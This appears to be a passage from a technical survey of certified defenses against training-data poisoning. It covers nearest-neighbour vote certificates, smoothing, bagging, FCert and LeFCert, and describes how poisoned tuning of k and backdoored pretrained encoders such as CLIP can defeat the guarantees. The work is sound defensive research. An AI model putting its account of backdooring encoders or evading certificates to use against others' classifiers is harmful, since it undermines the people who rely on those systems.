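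Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) randomly flip training labels, which protects against an attacker who changes only labels. For linear classifiers, they calculate the vote directly instead of training an ensemble, so the certificate is deterministic. Their method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flipped labels. Levine and Feizi raised this to 392 with a version of DPA for the same attacker. Because this attacker can't change the images, each base model can learn features from all of them and needs only the labels from its own part. Its clean accuracy was 89.02%, compared with 70.16% for the best ordinary DPA ensemble they tested on CIFAR-10.

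RAB, a defense by Maurice Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the features of every training example. Its certificate covers attacks that shift these features by up to a fixed total distance, summed over the whole training set, but not attacks that change labels. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate reported for a two-digit version of MNIST covered changes amounting to two pixels across 13,007 images.

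Binghui Wang and colleagues (2020) randomly flip the features and labels of the training examples and the features of the test input. Their certificate counts changed values, so replacing one MNIST example, which has 784 pixels and a label, can use up 785 changes. In the bagging paper, Jia and colleagues applied an extended version of this defense to the digits 1 and 7. With 50 poisoned examples, the defense had a certified accuracy of zero, against 96.95% for bagging. The 2022 benchmark did not include any smoothing method, so this result is the closest substitute. It suggests that smoothing methods would do badly against an attacker who can replace whole images, although they were not designed for that attacker.

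BagFlip, by Yuhao Zhang and colleagues (2022), trains on random samples and randomly flips features and labels. Its threat model can therefore limit both the number of poisoned examples and the number of features changed in each. The table shows what each method randomizes and what the attacker is allowed to change.

| Method | What the defender randomizes | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|
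| Label-flip smoothing | Labels | Change a limited number of labels |
| RAB | Training features | Move the whole training set by a limited total distance |
| Wang and colleagues' smoothing | Features and labels | Change a limited number of values |
| Bagging | Choice of examples | Add, remove or rewrite a limited number of examples |
| BagFlip | Choice of examples, features and labels | Change a limited number of features in a limited number of examples |
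| kNN and rNN | Nothing | Add, remove or rewrite a limited number of examples |

Rose and Oprea's 2026 framework covers many such combinations with a single method. It bounds how much the probability distributions of the noisy clean data and the noisy poisoned data can differ, as measured by an f-divergence, then finds the worst vote that this bound allows. If the original label still wins, the prediction is certified. For BagFlip's attackers, the framework gives the same certificates as BagFlip. It also handles cases that BagFlip cannot, such as changed labels in a ten-class problem with black-and-white pixels.

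Rose and Oprea tested it on the digits 1 and 7 against a backdoor attacker who could move each poisoned training image, and the test image, by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. With 2% of the training set poisoned, certified accuracy was over 45%, whereas RAB certified nothing once more than 0.5% was poisoned. Random sampling explains most of the difference, because each base model trains on only a few of the poisoned images. Unlike the nearest-neighbor certificate, the certificate they tested covers every trigger within the distance limit.

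The benefit of limiting the distance shrinks quickly as the limit grows. On MNIST with all ten digits and no trigger, the framework certified substantially larger attacks than plain bagging when each poisoned image could move by up to 1. At a distance of 2, it did barely better than bagging, because noise strong enough to hide a larger change also makes the digits hard to recognize. The MNIST experiments used 10,000 base models and did not include a nearest-neighbor classifier.

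## Later tests and the practical limits of the guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes that poisoned examples affect a prediction only by changing the votes of the input's nearest neighbors. In practice, people often choose k using the training data and measure distances with a network that somebody else trained. Both give an attacker other ways to change the prediction.

### Choosing k from poisoned data

Many kNN programs choose k by cross-validation. They split the training set into, say, ten groups, predict the labels of each group from the other nine, and repeat this for every candidate k. They then use the k with the lowest average error.

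Li and colleagues point out that a poisoned example can affect the choice of k without being close to the input. In their illustration, the three nearest neighbors favor one label and the five nearest favor another. Adding an example that is not among the three nearest changes the cross-validation errors, so the program picks k = 5 instead of k = 3, and the label changes. They call the 2022 approach "unsound" because it considers only poisoned examples near the input. This criticism is correct for a program that tunes k on untrusted data, but Theorem 1 applies to a fixed k.

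Their own method, for an attacker who inserted up to n examples, starts with a test called QuickCertify. It repeats their deletion check on the k + n nearest neighbors for every candidate k and requires every candidate to give the same label. If an input passes, its label is safe whichever k cross-validation would pick, so the program can skip cross-validation. The test usually takes less than a second, but it is strict. If k = 1 is a candidate, the n + 1 nearest examples must all have the same label.

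If an input fails, the program searches for a counterexample, a set of at most n training examples whose deletion changes the label. Trying every set is infeasible because there are more than 10^500 ways to delete 180 of MNIST's 60,000 images. For each candidate k, the program finds the smallest number of nearby deletions that could change the label and skips every set with fewer nearby deletions. It reruns cross-validation for the remaining sets, rechecking only the examples whose neighbors may have changed. A counterexample proves that the prediction depends on those examples, but not that anyone poisoned them.

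On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, checking every set for n = 2 took 3,086 seconds per input on average. The new method took 5 seconds and gave the same result on all 15 test inputs. The table shows its results on four larger datasets.

| Dataset | n | Certified | Counterexample found | Undecided | Undecided with the 2022 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 180 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 38.1% |
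| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 36% | 64% | 0% | 90% |
| Digits | 16 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 100% |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0% | 100% |

The last column makes the 2022 certificate look worse than it is. That certificate can't produce counterexamples, so it leaves every vulnerable input undecided. On CIFAR-10, 64% of inputs were vulnerable, and the certificate missed about 26% that were safe. It also allows for a stronger attacker, who can relabel and delete examples as well as insert them.

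The choice of k also matters. Li and colleagues write that the user of the 2022 method must supply k by hand, but they don't report the values they used. No vote can tolerate 180 poisoned examples unless k is at least 360, so k must have been at least that large on MNIST. On Digits, the certificate covered 170 of 180 inputs at n = 1 and none at n = 16, as would happen with any k from 3 to 31 if most neighbors agreed. A larger k might have certified some of those inputs but lowered clean accuracy.

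Li and colleagues don't distinguish label changes caused by a different k from those caused by different neighbors, so their experiments prove that the problem exists but don't show how common it is.

The simplest solution is to fix k before collecting the data or to choose it on a small trusted dataset. The same applies to the radius in rNN and anything else that a program computes from the training set. For example, if the program rescales each feature by its average and spread, one extreme poisoned example could change every distance at once.

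A defender who has to tune k on untrusted data can use the idea behind QuickCertify. If every candidate k gives the same label, the smallest of their Theorem 1 guarantees holds no matter which k the program picks. This is useful only if all the candidates are large, because k = 1 always has a guarantee of zero.

### Trusting the feature extractor

Jia and colleagues found that replacing HOG features with CLIP features raised kNN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 43.0 percentage points at e = 500. They assumed that nobody had poisoned CLIP.

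The proof does not apply if the defender trains the feature extractor on the same untrusted data that supplies the votes. One poisoned example could then change the extractor, and therefore the distances between all the examples, so it could change far more than one vote.

If someone else trained the extractor on other data, the distances are fixed and the proof still holds, but the label it certifies may be wrong. For example, the extractor could have a backdoor that places any image with a certain trigger among the training images of the attacker's class. Almost all of the neighbors would then have the attacker's label, and Theorem 1 would certify that label against a large number of poisoned examples.

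*The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes several ways of putting such backdoors into image encoders, including poisoning the pretraining data and altering a finished encoder's parameters. Jia, Liu and Gong, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, developed an attack of the second kind, BadEncoder. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), poisoning even an extremely small share of CLIP's training data can tie a trigger to a concept of the attacker's choice. Developers usually use CLIP without retraining it, so a backdoor would carry over to whatever they build with it.

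Users have few ways to check a downloaded encoder. Most existing defenses need the encoder's training data, as *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes, and outside users rarely have it. That paper proposes a detector that needs only the encoder and the test input. Such detectors may help, but they don't offer the kind of proof the vote does. Hand-designed features such as HOG avoid the problem entirely but lose the 43 points.

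### Small training sets

A vote among five neighbors can tolerate at most two poisoned examples. Increasing the number of neighbors, k, helps little in few-shot classification, where the user has only a few labeled examples per class, called support samples. If each class has five, a vote among more than five neighbors has to include samples from other classes.

A vote also ignores how far away each neighbor is. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, used this information to build a classifier for few-shot tasks. (Jia is the first author of the 2022 nearest-neighbor paper.) For each class, FCert measures the distance from the test input to every support sample, discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average. With five samples per class, the default is to discard two distances at each end, which leaves only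 the middle one. Here is an example with invented distances:

| Class | Distances from the test image | Middle distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 4 |
| Cat | 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 |

The five nearest images are four dogs and a cat, so Theorem 1 guarantees the vote against one poisoned example. FCert can withstand two:

- If the attacker replaces two dog images with distant ones, the middle distance for dogs rises to 7, which is still below 8.
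- If the attacker replaces two cat images with very close ones, the middle distance for cats falls to 6, which is still above 4.
- If the attacker replaces one of each, the middle distances become 5 and 7.

In general, the certificate compares the highest average the attacker could give the predicted class with the lowest it could give any other class. The result is exact, since an attack with one more example can change the label or create a tie. FCert can never tolerate the loss of half the samples in a class, so with five per class the limit is still two. Its advantage is that more predictions reach that limit, because the neighbors don't have to be unanimous. However, FCert assumes that every class keeps the same number of samples, whereas Theorem 1 holds even if the attacker relabels examples freely.

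Wang and colleagues tested FCert on three image datasets, using features from CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. FCert had higher certified accuracy than kNN, bagging and DPA, and about the same clean accuracy as standard few-shot methods that provide no certificate.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeFCert, which compares the test image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" as well as with the support samples. It can do this because CLIP turns both text and images into vectors. An attacker can't poison these phrases by changing the images. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot dataset of small color photographs, with five classes and ten samples per class.

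| Method | No poisoning | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |

With three poisoned samples, LeFCert certified twice as many images as kNN, a difference of 48 percentage points that Lai and colleagues describe as a 100% lead. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes it by two points. This sample is large enough to establish LeFCert's lead over kNN, but the smaller gaps in the table are less reliable.

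All four methods fail at five poisoned samples, when the attacker can control half of a class. Certifying against more poisoned samples requires assuming a weaker attacker. One variant of LeFCert assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each poisoned image, and adds noise that a second network then removes. On tieredImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, it certified 48% of images against seven poisoned samples. It took about an hour to process 50 images, compared with about five seconds for the basic version.

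Another variant, like joint certification for rNN, certifies a group of test images against one shared poisoning budget. It checks every way of dividing the budget among the classes. With four poisoned samples, this variant raised certified accuracy from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS and from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet.

FCert and LeFCert both rely on a pretrained encoder to work with only a few examples, so the encoder must be trustworthy. Wang and colleagues assume that it comes from a trusted provider. They argue that known targeted attacks on pretraining data affect the features of only a few chosen images, while untargeted attacks require control of the whole pretraining set. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary poisoning, but a backdoor can affect any image that carries the trigger.

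### What the guarantee covers in a backdoor attack

Against a backdoor attack, the nearest-neighbor certificate guarantees only that an image with the trigger gets the same label as it would from a clean training set. If the trigger also causes a classifier trained on clean data to mislabel the image, the attack succeeds even though the certificate is correct.

For a single prediction, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The image arrives with the trigger already on it, so the defender can count the votes of the image's neighbors and apply Theorem 1 as usual. But Jia and colleagues measured the published accuracy figures with only one trigger, the white square. A bound on accuracy against an unknown trigger would have to account for every trigger the attacker might use.

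Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a clean classifier. Jia and colleagues treat them as a separate problem from poisoning and cite several papers that construct them for nearest-neighbor classifiers.

The framework by Rose and Oprea addresses both problems together, because its certificate guarantees the label that the clean input would get from the clean training set. The framework requires adding noise to the test input and training many models.

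A simpler method, which Jia and colleagues don't include, gives a similar guarantee for rNN. Suppose a trigger can move the input by at most δ, measured in the same features as the radius r. By the triangle inequality, every training example within r − δ of the original input still votes, and no example beyond r + δ can vote. The defender can count the winning label's examples within r − δ and each other label's examples within r + δ. If the first count exceeds each of the others by more than 2e, the prediction stays the same even when the trigger and e poisoned examples are combined.

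In the spam filter from the first section, with r = 2.2 and δ = 0.1, four spam messages lie within 2.1 of the new message and one legitimate message lies within 2.3. The difference is 3, so the label survives one poisoned message. With δ = 0.2, a second legitimate message could vote, and the difference falls to 2. The label then survives one poisoned message only if ties go to spam. In practice, it is hard to find a δ that covers realistic triggers, because a small sticker can change some features a great deal.

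### Running costs

A nearest-neighbor classifier must keep the whole training set and search it for every prediction. Storage is rarely a problem. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 288 features per image, or about 58 megabytes for 50,000 images at four bytes per number. They estimate that one prediction on MNIST may take up to a minute and that tuning k may take 30 minutes, so fixing k in advance also saves time. Once the votes are counted, computing the certificate takes only one subtraction and one division.

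The proof covers only exact search, which takes longer as the training set grows. Approximate search is faster because it skips most of the comparisons, but it can miss some true neighbors, and poisoned examples might also affect which clean neighbors it finds.

Ensembles do most of their computation during training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* reports times for DPA on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small training images. Training 16 narrow networks on separate parts of the data took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network on all of it. Labeling 50,000 images took about two minutes with the ensemble and 15 seconds with the single network. But an ensemble of 16 networks can tolerate at most eight added or removed examples, and tolerating more requires more networks.

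Nearest-neighbor methods take negligible computing time in few-shot tasks. Wang and colleagues measured about 9 milliseconds per test image for kNN and 8 for FCert, including preparation, compared with almost 300 for bagging.

### Exact certificates for trained models

For kNN with a fixed k, counting votes gives the exact number of poisoned examples that one prediction can tolerate. This number is much harder to find for classifiers that learn parameters from the data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete for linear classifiers and offers methods for computing upper and lower bounds instead.

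In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found exact answers for very small models. They write the attack and training as one optimization problem, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes each training example and equations for every training step. The goal is to maximize the number of test errors. A solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. When the damage from the best attack found equals this limit, the solver has proved that no attack is worse. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

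All the experiments used a model with a single linear layer, and the training sets had 80, 100 and 320 examples. On the set of 100, with a limit of one hour per problem, the solver proved its answer exact only for attacks that flipped fewer than six labels. Earlier methods that bound the effect of each training step certified nothing in these experiments. The exact results apply to only one random starting point and one ordering of the training data, so retraining with a different seed would require a new proof.
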